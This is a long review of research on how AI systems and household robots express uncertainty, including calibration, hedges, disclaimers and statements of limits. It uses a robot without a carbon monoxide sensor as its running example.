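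Some newer robots use models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that these models are miscalibrated too. They tested two simple corrections: combining confidence estimates from several wordings of an instruction, and rescaling the confidence separately for each part of a movement. Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, prompted agents in Minecraft to state their confidence. Step-by-step reasoning improved calibration, but the agents still had trouble estimating their uncertainty, partly because they could misperceive a scene as well as make a bad decision about it.

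### Whether a model's words match its confidence

Even a robot that estimates its uncertainty well must put it into words, and language models do this badly by default. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its answers and never declined to give one. Training probably contributes to this. Companies that train a model on people's preferences often use a second model to score its answers, and Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which such scoring models gave lower scores to hedged statements.

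Tao and colleagues trained a small program on human ratings to convert phrases such as "I believe" or "it's possible" into percentages, then compared those percentages with how often the answers were right. On SimpleQA, the discrimination of GPT-5's unprompted hedges was 50%, no better than chance, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 62%. When the researchers told the models to hedge if they were unsure, Claude's discrimination rose to 82% and its calibration error fell from 54 points to 20. The instruction hardly helped GPT-5. Its discrimination rose to 53% and its calibration error stayed at 47 points. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume an instruction that works with one model will work with another.

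These tests judge hedges by what people take them to mean. A model might instead use hedges in a consistent way of its own, for instance by saying "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 80%. An engineer could then translate the model's words into ones that people would understand correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this idea with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated each model's internal confidence from repeated answers and averaged it for each hedge. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again:

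| Model | Error on the same set of questions | Error on a different set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points |

A translation made from trivia questions would therefore work less well for questions about smoke alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the most stable, but this may be partly because its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence.

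Most of the models ranked their expressions in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings was 0.86 when the researchers included unhedged statements and 0.39 when they left them out. A hedge from such a model may therefore be a usable sign of some doubt, but the difference between "probably" and "possibly" gives the listener little information.

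Sometimes a robot gets a probability estimate from another system, such as a fire-prediction program, and only has to put it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events including floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions. For each set, a model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers scored each model on whether its stronger phrases went with higher values, and deducted points if it used only a few of the phrases.

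GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases came within about 8 percentage points of experts' usage on average. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly used phrases such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were tightly grouped or widely spread. Giving them the summary figures did not help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than doing the statistics. A different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's uncertainty score to 0.57, still well below its likelihood score.

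This gap could matter a good deal for safety advice. A 30% chance of fire estimated from several working sensors is better supported than a 30% chance estimated from one blurred camera image. GPT-5.4 could describe the 30% well in either case, but could not reliably tell the listener how well supported it was.

### The sensor the robot does not have

Better calibration would not solve the problem of the carbon monoxide alarm. The same alarm could sound in two houses, one filling with carbon monoxide and the other with a faulty alarm, and each resident could ask their robot the same question. If neither robot has a gas sensor, both could receive the same camera image, sound and words. Any measure of uncertainty calculated from those inputs, such as word probabilities, a stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers, would then be the same in both houses.

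Suppose eight such alarms in ten are false. A perfectly calibrated robot would give an 80% chance of a false alarm in both houses. That answer is honest, but it is the same for the residents in danger as for everyone else. A less well calibrated model might blame the battery all 20 times it was asked, and this agreement would look like strong evidence even though it contained no information about the air.

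Conformal prediction does not help either. Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes everything relevant in the surroundings, and here the text leaves out the gas. They also assume that the person answers the robot's question correctly. This is reasonable when the robot asks which bowl the person meant, because the person knows. But a resident asked whether there is gas in the hallway knows no more than the robot, so it matters who else the robot can ask.

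The 10% error allowance is also far too high, because a one-in-ten-thousand chance of gas is enough to justify going outside. With *N* past cases, the smallest allowance that produces a threshold is 1/(*N* + 1), which is 1% for 99 cases. An allowance of one in ten thousand would require 9,999 recorded alarms, all similar to those the robot will face. With fewer, the procedure keeps every option and the robot always asks.

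The maker knows which sensors the robot lacks, so a simple rule can handle this gap without a confidence score. The rule could match each kind of question to the sensors needed to answer it, and stop the robot from judging whether the air is safe when it lacks the sensors to do so.

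## Saying "I'm not sure": uncertainty in a robot's words

A robot with a usable estimate of its uncertainty still has to convey it to the listener. In speech, it would normally use a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". People hedge when they are unsure, but also to be polite. A colleague who says "maybe check the date on that invoice" has usually already seen that the date is wrong. A listener has to work out which kind of hedge a robot is using, and some research on how robots should give advice has recommended hedges purely for politeness.

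### Hedging to be polite

Advice can offend people because it implies that they are doing something badly. Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013), in *How a robot should give advice*, tested whether softer wording would make a robot's advice easier to accept. According to Steele's *Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (2014), the team filmed beginners making cupcakes while an actor told them what to do, then made copies with the same soundtrack but a robot superimposed on the actor. Some scripts gave plain instructions. Others added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", discourse markers (words like "well" and "you know" that carry no information), or both.

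Viewers found human and robot helpers more likeable and less controlling when the helpers used either form of softer wording. A follow-up study, Strait, Canning and Scheutz's *Let Me Tell You!* (2014), reports that viewers also found these helpers more considerate. The softer wording improved viewers' opinions of robots more than of people, perhaps because viewers did not expect a machine to talk that way.

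The hedges in these videos were scripted and did not reflect how sure anyone was. Fussell told Steele that people hedge "even when they know exactly", because it sounds more polite. IEEE Spectrum's *Polite Robot Overlords Will Be More Persuasive* reports that hedging also made the helpers seem more competent, and *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making* (2020) summarises research in which politeness made robots seem more trustworthy. A polite hedge may therefore make people more willing to follow doubtful advice, which is the opposite of what a safeguard against overtrust should do.

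Polite hedges also make real ones less informative, much as false alarms weaken a warning. A robot might give 100 pieces of advice and hedge the 20 it seriously doubts. If it also hedges 60% of the other 80 to be polite, only 20 of its 68 hedges (29%) reflect serious doubt.

Designers can probably avoid this problem with little downside. In Torrey and colleagues' videos, discourse markers alone made helpers more acceptable, and adding hedges brought no further improvement. A robot could therefore say "well, let's turn the oven down" when it is sure, and keep "I think" for when it isn't.

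A robot's advice may not need softening at all, because people seem to care less about softening when the robot is advising them personally. Strait and colleagues had 45 students and staff at Tufts University either watch a video of a robot teaching someone to draw or take the drawing lesson themselves. The polite robot used hedges, but also praise and phrases such as "let's". People found it more likeable and less controlling overall, but only those who watched the video found it more considerate. Of the 15 viewers, 12 preferred the polite version, while 18 of the 30 people who took the lesson preferred the direct one. The latter is close to an even split, so the study shows that people receiving advice had a weaker preference for politeness, not that they clearly disliked it.

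### How sure the speaker usually sounds

Hedges differ greatly in strength, and a hedge's effect can depend on what else the speaker says. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, studied both with a trivia game. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing.

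In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents. One used only confident and moderately confident phrases, and the other only moderate and weak ones. The share of replies that people relied on was:

| Opening words | Usually confident agent | Usually unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, such as "I'm certain it's" | 95.2% | not used |
| Moderate, such as "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52.4% | 57.4% |
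| Weak, such as "It could be" | not used | 9.6% |

The choice of phrase had a very large effect on how often people relied on the agent, and how confident the agent usually sounded had a smaller one. People relied on the same moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure. "I'm pretty sure" expresses more confidence than usual from that agent, but less than usual from one that normally sounds certain.

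If a robot hedges everything, saying "it could be" about the weather, the recipe and the television schedule, then "I'm pretty sure it's the battery" will sound like a firm statement by comparison. Its owner may also stop asking it questions. In the game, only 39.8% of players wanted to work with the unsure agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one, and they rated the unsure agent as less competent. The game may exaggerate these differences because each player met both agents in one sitting, while most households would have one robot and nothing to compare it with.

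People also relied on weakly hedged replies more often when the question was about mathematics (14.6% of the time) than when it was about law (7.3%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at mathematics. If so, residents may discount a robot's hedges on any subject where they expect machines to do well. They might reasonably expect a robot with a camera and a microphone to know what is going on in the house.

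Adding a friendly greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made agents seem a good deal warmer but raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. The paper's summary reports that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. That figure compares players who formed different impressions of the agent, so it doesn't measure the effect of greetings.

### First-person doubt

A robot can present doubt as its own ("I'm not sure") or as a general fact ("it's not clear"). In marketing research by Oba and Berger, personal hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "it feels like". But Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, found that first-person doubt put people off advice more than impersonal doubt did. They suggest that the first person strengthens whatever message it carries, so it would make "I think it's the battery"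 a stronger recommendation and "I'm not sure" a stronger warning.

Their experiment is the most informative on how hedges affect decisions. They asked 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. Participants could use any source. One group had no AI, while the others saw replies from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these replies from real Microsoft Copilot answers and selected them so that four were right and four were wrong.

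For two of the groups, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a hedge in place of a plain "yes" or "no". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw general ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each reply stayed the same. The results, averaged over hedged and unhedged replies, were:

| | No AI | Plain replies | General hedges | First-person hedges |
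|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement, raised accuracy and made people less willing to use the system, and all three effects were statistically significant. Agreement also fell and accuracy rose with general hedges, but these changes were not statistically significant.

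The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the AI was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, no better than a coin toss, while people without it got about three-quarters of the answers right. Anything that made people ignore the AI would have improved their results, including a warning that put them off good and bad advice equally. First-person hedges brought people's accuracy almost back to what it would have been without the AI. Their reluctance to use such an unreliable AI again was sensible and should count in favour of the hedges, though it would be a loss if the AI were usually right.

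People in the first-person group still agreed with 73.4% of the hedged replies, whereas Zhou and colleagues' players relied on weakly hedged ones less than 10% of the time. The difference is probably due to what followed the hedge. Zhou and colleagues' players saw no answer and could decline without penalty. Kim and colleagues' participants saw a definite answer with a paragraph of plausible explanation and links, and they had to submit something. A resident who asks a robot about an alarm is in much the same position as Kim and colleagues' participants, because the robot gives its guess right after expressing doubt and the resident has to do something next.

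### Whether hedges make people more selective

A useful hedge has to make people reject bad advice more than good advice. To see whether these hedges did, Kim and colleagues made an exploratory comparison of the questions the AI got right with those it got wrong. The share of final answers that were right was:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain replies | 88.5% | 33.0% |
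| General hedges: replies without one | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General hedges: replies with one | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person hedges: replies without one | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedges: replies with one | 89.2% | 52.0% |

When an adviser used a first-person hedge, people followed its right advice 3 percentage points less often and its wrong advice 8.4 points less often. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the hedge would reduce harm as long as following wrong advice was more than 0.36 times as bad as rejecting right advice. If the adviser were right 80% of the time and people reacted in the same way, this break-even ratio would be 1.4. For a general hedge, which made people miss more right answers, it would be 3.1. Both are below the ratio of 4 for a blanket warning that reduces how often people follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, although the figures behind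 them are uncertain.

This selectivity is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to work out which answers to doubt. They must have found that out elsewhere, most likely because the hedges prompted them to look. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged replies and 23% of unhedged ones. Thirteen people in the two hedged groups wrote that the AI's uncertainty had led them to search, and eleven that it had led them to use the links in the reply.

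The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have worked the same way. If so, part of a hedge's benefit depends on what the listener can consult afterwards.

The table also shows that the two kinds of hedge had different effects. When wrong advice carried no hedge, people who had seen general hedges elsewhere were right about as often as people who never saw a hedge (32.8% and 33.0%). People in the first-person group did better (43.6%). One reading is that "it's unclear" made people doubt a particular answer, while "I'm not sure" made them doubt the system as a whole. People's own explanations fit this reading. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), and those who saw general ones were more likely to blame conflicting information or a hard question.

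If a robot is poor at a whole class of questions, its makers might want its "I'm not sure" to make users doubt its other answers on the subject too, since that doubt is appropriate. If the robot is usually reliable and has trouble with one question, they would want users to doubt only that answer.

### More detail about the doubt

If a hedge on a whole answer is crude, a more detailed signal might seem better, since it could show people which part of an answer to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people with university degrees and no medical job. Their task closely followed Kim and colleagues', with eight medical questions and an AI that was right on four of them. The signals were graphics on a screen:

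- A bar showed one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- Red shading marked individual words, with darker red for more uncertainty.

None of the signals reliably improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, including the one that saw no signal. The shading made people agree with the AI more often (73.0%, compared with 67.4% without a signal). The increase was about 6 percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so people relied on it more but not more selectively. Bo and colleagues had found that a similar kind of highlighting made people follow the advice less. Perhaps people who see a few red words in an answer assume the rest has been checked, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

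The diagram led people to check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% without a signal. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the diagram itself. One participant wrote that there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised all the key information.

A talking robot cannot shade its words, but it could easily produce a spoken version of the diagram. It might say it is fairly sure that the alarm is eight years old and that old alarms often fail, but less sure about the wiring. This sounds thorough and, like the diagram, would give the impression that someone has already done the checking. A detailed statement of doubt may therefore keep people relying on the robot, whereas the short one in Kim and colleagues' experiment led them to consult other sources.

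### What people take confidence to mean

People cannot use an AI's stated confidence properly if they misunderstand it, and they disagree about what it means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a figure such as 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

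These differences affect what people do. Someone who hears "I'm 85% sure the air is safe" as a probability knows there is a 15% chance of danger and should leave at once. If they hear it as "I have checked, and most of it is fine", they might go back to bed.

Most of Kim and colleagues' participants understood hedges better than that. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 said that the AI hedged because it could not answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the AI was trying to seem human, protecting its makers from liability, or following a rule about medical questions, and these reasons would let them ignore the hedge. These people had seen only eight replies. Someone who had heard a robot say "I'm not sure, but" every evening for a year would have much more reason to treat it as a habit of speech.

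Warren and colleagues then ran a far larger experiment, showing each of 5,151 Americans one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. Most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence telling them to double-check.

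The signs had very little effect. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, so they thought even the low-confidence answers were more accurate than not. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of sign no longer affected how much people trusted the chatbot.

Participants were rating a stranger's conversation, and people might pay more attention to a sign of low confidence about a drug they were about to take. Still, the sample was large enough to detect a strong reaction if there had been one. Trust also fell further after a wrong answer given with high confidence, which gives makers a reason to be cautious about making their systems sound sure.

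### Stated confidence when there is danger

Two studies asked people to make decisions about danger without putting them at risk. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt showed 606 members of the Dutch public a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a burning building. Viewers imagined themselves as the first responder and rated how likely they were to send a team in, wait for help or do nothing.

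One group was told nothing about the chatbot's reliability. Another was told beforehand that it was about 75% correct. A third was told this too, and also saw information in the chatbot's messages coloured dark blue if it was about 75% certain and light blue if it was about 25% certain. The groups differed only slightly in trust and choice of action, and the differences were not statistically significant.

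One reason may be that many viewers missed the signal. When asked, only 62% of the group with colours and 51% of the group with the general figure said they had received any information about reliability. The researchers had already excluded people who rushed through the task or did badly on questions about the video, so a less attentive audience might have missed the signal more often.

The 75% figure was also close to what people already believed. Viewers given no information guessed that the chatbot was about 69% reliable, and those given the figure put it at about 70%. A warning can only change behaviour if it differs from what people already expect. The colours added new information by marking which facts were doubtful, but they made no clear difference to what people chose to do.

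The warnings may even have impaired memory. When the chatbot used humanlike language, viewers who received reliability information remembered fewer facts about the fire, scoring 5.0 out of 7 with the general figure and 4.8 with the colours, compared with 5.6 without either. When the chatbot was terse and machine-like, the information made no difference to memory. The researchers did not expect this result and want others to repeat the test before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a robot that speaks in a humanlike way and adds "I'm only about 75% sure" to an evacuation instruction may cause people to forget which staircase it recommended.

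Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, studied a situation closer to that of a robot giving safety advice. They recruited 160 people online to search a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot entered each building first, scanned it for gunmen and chemical weapons, and declared it safe or dangerous. The human then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took about 30 seconds. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again.

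Some people had a robot that was always right, while others had one with a faulty camera that sometimes called a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Some robots only announced their verdict, some added their confidence, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment", and some listed what each sensor had detected. The faulty robot's confidence was lower when it was wrong, because its other sensors sometimes contradicted the camera. Its stated confidence was therefore evidence of whether it was right, unlike the random hedges in the medical experiments.

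Wang and colleagues report that the added explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance. That finding is about explanations in general, so it does not show how much the stated confidence contributed compared with the sensor reports.

The game shows how a number can be more useful than a hedge. Suppose putting the gear on and taking it off takes one minute, and dying adds a ten-minute penalty. The gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 1/10, so a player should wear it unless the robot is at least 90% sure that the building is safe. At 78%, the player should put it on. If the robot says only "I'm not completely sure", the player can't tell whether it is at least 90% sure.

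The game was also unusually favourable to the safeguard. Players always knew of an easy and effective alternative to trusting the robot. They also found out after every building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn how far to rely on its stated confidence. By contrast, a household might hear its carbon monoxide alarm once in ten years and never find out what caused it.

### "I'm not sure, but it may be the battery"

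The robot in the hallway could tell the resident, "I'm not sure." That answer is honest, and if eight in ten such alarms are false, it isn't overconfident. Whether it is safer than silence depends on what the resident would do if the robot said nothing.

Of the experiments described here, only the one by Kim and colleagues compares a hedged answer with no answer. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.0% of the time with plain replies, 52.0% with a first-person hedge and 64.7% with no AI. The hedge therefore recovered about three-fifths of the accuracy lost to the wrong answer. People probably check less when they are given an answer, and a hedge restores only some of that checking. They drew on their own internet search for 93% of their answers without an AI and 19% with plain replies, though many people given plain replies used the links that the AI provided.

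When the AI was right, people did better with a hedged reply (89.2%) than with none (77.9%). A hedged guess is therefore better than silence if the guess is right often enough. Let *r* be the share of guesses that are right, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to go wrong because of a bad guess than to go wrong for lack of a good one. A hedged guess gains 11.3 percentage points when it is right and loses 12.7 when it is wrong, so it is better than silence when

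*r* × 11.3 > *k* × (1 − *r*) × 12.7.

If both mistakes are equally bad (*k* = 1), a hedged guess is worth offering when it is right more than 53% of the time, whereas an unhedged answer has to be right more than 75% of the time. On ordinary questions, a robot can therefore reasonably offer some guesses with a hedge that it should not offer without one.

The carbon monoxide alarm is different because one mistake is far worse than the other. If the battery is to blame in eight cases out of ten, the hedged guess is better than silence only when *k* is below about 3.6. With *k* at 10,000, the figure used earlier for how much worse it is to die in bed than to spend half an hour in the cold, the guess would have to be right more than 99.99% of the time.

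These numbers come from people answering medical questions at a desk, so we can't use them to predict how many residents would go back to bed. A hedge may help less in the hallway, because the resident can't turn to a search engine, which seems to be the main way a hedge helps. But the alarm is still sounding, and that is also a warning. If the robot says nothing, it doesn't weaken that warning, whereas a guess about the battery gives the resident a reason to ignore it.

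However, some residents would blame the battery even if the robot said nothing, and "I'm not sure" might make a few of them reconsider. Zhou and colleagues' players rarely relied on an agent that said "it could be". But the robot's sentence would do more good than harm only if it persuaded more people to leave than to stay. Suppose that 60 residents in 100 would leave if the robot were silent. If the guess persuades 15 of them to stay, the hedge would have to persuade more than 15 of the other 40 to leave. That seems unlikely, because those 40 already blame the battery and have just heard the robot suggest the same thing.

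The guess about the battery causes the harm, because "I'm not sure" on its own gives nobody a reason to go back to bed. A robot that can't sense the gas should therefore not mention the battery, however likely it is to be the cause.

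## Stating limitations in advance

A robot with no gas sensor can tell the household so on the first day, long before an alarm sounds. Makers can choose between several kinds of standing notice, and these give the listener very different amounts to act on:

| Notice | Example | What the listener can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I can make mistakes." | Check everything, or nothing |
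| Specific incapacity | "I cannot detect carbon monoxide." | Ignore the robot's opinion on whether the air is safe |
| Current fault | "My camera stopped working this morning." | Ignore what it says about the room until someone repairs it |
| Machine disclosure | "I am a robot." | Avoid mistaking it for a person |

A robot can report a fault only if it notices that something has broken, but it can state what it is unable to do without detecting a fault. Fault reports also go out of date, which may be why people still followed the Georgia Tech robot after being told it had broken down.

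Saying "I am a robot" is useful on the telephone, where a caller could be fooled, but a resident looking at a humanoid in the hallway already knows it is a robot. The statement also doesn't indicate which advice to doubt, and it may even increase people's trust, as the sign on the Georgia Tech robot seems to have done.

### Why a specific statement is more useful

A general disclaimer such as "I can make mistakes" doesn't help someone choose between their own answer and the robot's. They need to know which answer is more likely to be right on the question at hand. The disclaimer is true of a robot that is right 51% of the time, of one that is right 99% of the time, and of the person choosing.

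Imagine a robot that answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. Twenty of the questions are about the air in the house, and without a sensor it gets only 10 of those right. If a notice makes people follow right and wrong advice less often by the same amount, the break-even ratio depends only on which answers the notice affects:

| Notice | Right answers affected | Wrong answers affected | Break-even ratio |
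|---|---|---|---|
| "I can make mistakes" | 950 | 50 | 19 |
| "I can't tell whether the air is safe" | 10 | 10 | 1 |

People who heed the general disclaimer reject many right answers for each wrong one, as they would with any blanket warning from a reliable robot. The specific statement about the air does more good than harm as long as following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. People still can't tell the robot's right answers about the air from its wrong ones, but they lose little by ignoring them all.

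The specific statement does not help with the other 40 wrong answers, because a maker can only announce the limits it knows about. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), on healthcare robots in family homes, notes that someone with authorised access could maliciously change the robot's information, for example in a case of domestic abuse. A notice given on the first day would not reveal this. Limits also change over time, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that a robot's software may improve while its owner still judges it by the first demonstration, or that its hardware may wear out while the owner grows more confident.

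The wording of the limitation also matters. If the robot says only "I have no carbon monoxide sensor", the resident still has to work out that its opinion of the battery is no evidence about the air. The robot can state that conclusion directly by saying "I can never tell you whether the air is safe". If it adds "When the alarm sounds, go outside and call for help", the resident also learns a better course of action while they are awake enough to take it in.

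Research on chatbots gives some support for stating limitations specifically. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice and check false information from AI systems. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, mainly because of a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. But the evidence is thin, and none of the experiments compared topics, so nobody knows whether people are more sceptical of a chatbot's answers about medicine than of its answers about recipes.

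### A robot that called itself fallible

People can hear a robot admit that it makes mistakes and still defer to it most of the time. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people each played the operator of an armed drone.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that a mistake could kill children.

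The robot was life-size, and participants met it either in the room or as a projection on a screen. It said that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and stressed that the decisions were up to the participant. Its opinions were in fact random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. Participants did not find out during the task whether any answer was correct.

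When the robot disagreed, people reversed 58.3% of their judgements about the target and went against their first judgement in 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on the screen.

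People could partly tell when the robot was wrong. Assuming their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they gave in to about 53% of its wrong objections and 72% of its right ones. But most first answers were right, so most of the robot's objections were wrong. For every 100 disagreements, people changed about 38 right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 20 wrong ones.

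People who switched to the robot's answer weren't especially convinced by it. Their confidence averaged 49% before the robot disagreed and 48% after they switched, while those who kept their own answer had started at 66%. A reminder that the robot is fallible does little for someone who already feels at least as fallible. Knowing that the robot was right only half the time would have been far more useful.

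Every participant heard the robot say it could make mistakes, so the experiment can't measure the effect of that statement. Without it, people might have reversed 58% or 80% of their judgements. The result is still a warning to any maker who expects a disclaimer to be enough to prevent overtrust. The robot's introduction may also have undermined its own disclaimer, since it mentioned a relevant skill as well, and people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to switch. The killing was simulated, but participants reported taking the task seriously.

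### A trial of ChatGPT's own warning

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, all written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis for each. The student then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Only one group also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

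Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The difference is negligible, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the warning could have been from roughly 8% to 32%.

These students also gave the advice about half as much weight as people gave advice in an earlier pooled analysis of similar experiments, so there was little overreliance for a warning to reduce. Kiyak and colleagues suggest that the students' opinion of ChatGPT was already so low that a warning could hardly lower it further. Each case also fitted both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning made students better at rejecting bad advice.

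The warning may have made some students think harder about a diagnosis they were going to keep anyway. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059).

Holbrook and colleagues' participants gave in to advice nearly four times as often as medical students judging a written case. The students could check the advice against their own knowledge, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. The resident in the hallway is more like Holbrook's participants and has nothing to reread, whereas the people whom a disclaimer helped in Bo and colleagues' experiment could reread their logic problems.

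### Robots that describe their limits aloud

Makers may worry that a robot which admits its limits will put customers off. An experiment with a robot waiter suggests otherwise. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, recruited 120 people to visit a pretend restaurant, where a humanoid robot 1.6 metres tall seated them and took their order. It ran without a human operator, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce its replies. Each person had three conversations with one of three versions:

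- The baseline robot apologised when it noticed a misunderstanding and carried on.
- The reactive robot explained its limits only when a problem arose, by telling the guest what it had heard and what it had expected to hear.
- The proactive robot warned guests at the start that it might have trouble understanding them, asked them to repeat themselves if so, and said it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation.

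After leaving out seven people, mostly because of technical problems, the researchers compared the ratings that guests gave after their first conversation:

| | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Willingness to use again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Trust in performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |

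The early warning significantly raised enjoyment and willingness to use the robot again compared with the baseline. (The reported test statistic for willingness is too small to be significant, but the averages and their spread support a difference.) Guests also spoke more conversationally to the robot that gave the early warning. Ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline when the robot explained its limits only after a problem.

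This is encouraging for makers, but less so for anyone hoping that a limitation statement will reduce overtrust. Trust in the proactive robot was slightly, but not significantly, higher than in the baseline robot. The robot also gave no safety advice, and nobody had to decide whether to follow a wrong answer. Its warning concerned its hearing, a limit that guests would soon have discovered anyway, whereas a resident can live with a robot for years without finding out that it can't detect gas.

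People may change how they talk to a machine without learning much about what it can do. In *Transparent conversational agents*, 56 people each had three spoken conversations with an agent that either described its capabilities or didn't. Those who heard the descriptions spoke in longer sentences, but their understanding of the agent's capabilities did not differ significantly from the other group's. If a resident hears about the missing sensor and still thinks the robot can judge the air, the statement has not met the second of the five conditions.

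Only one of these robot studies deliberately used a statement of limits to lower trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023), people played a guessing game with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall, which a hidden operator controlled. They were playing for a chocolate, which they could lose. The robot first tried to build trust by showing skill and referring to objects in the room. It then described its weaknesses to prepare players for an error. Later it turned against the player, and finally apologised.

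Trust changed significantly over the game, falling after the betrayal and recovering after the apology. But Jelínek and Fischer do not report a separate test of the stage in which the robot described its limits. Technical problems also reduced the sample from 24 people to 14, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. Designers therefore can't learn from this study whether a frank statement of limits lowers trust, or by how much.

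### Notices that people stop hearing

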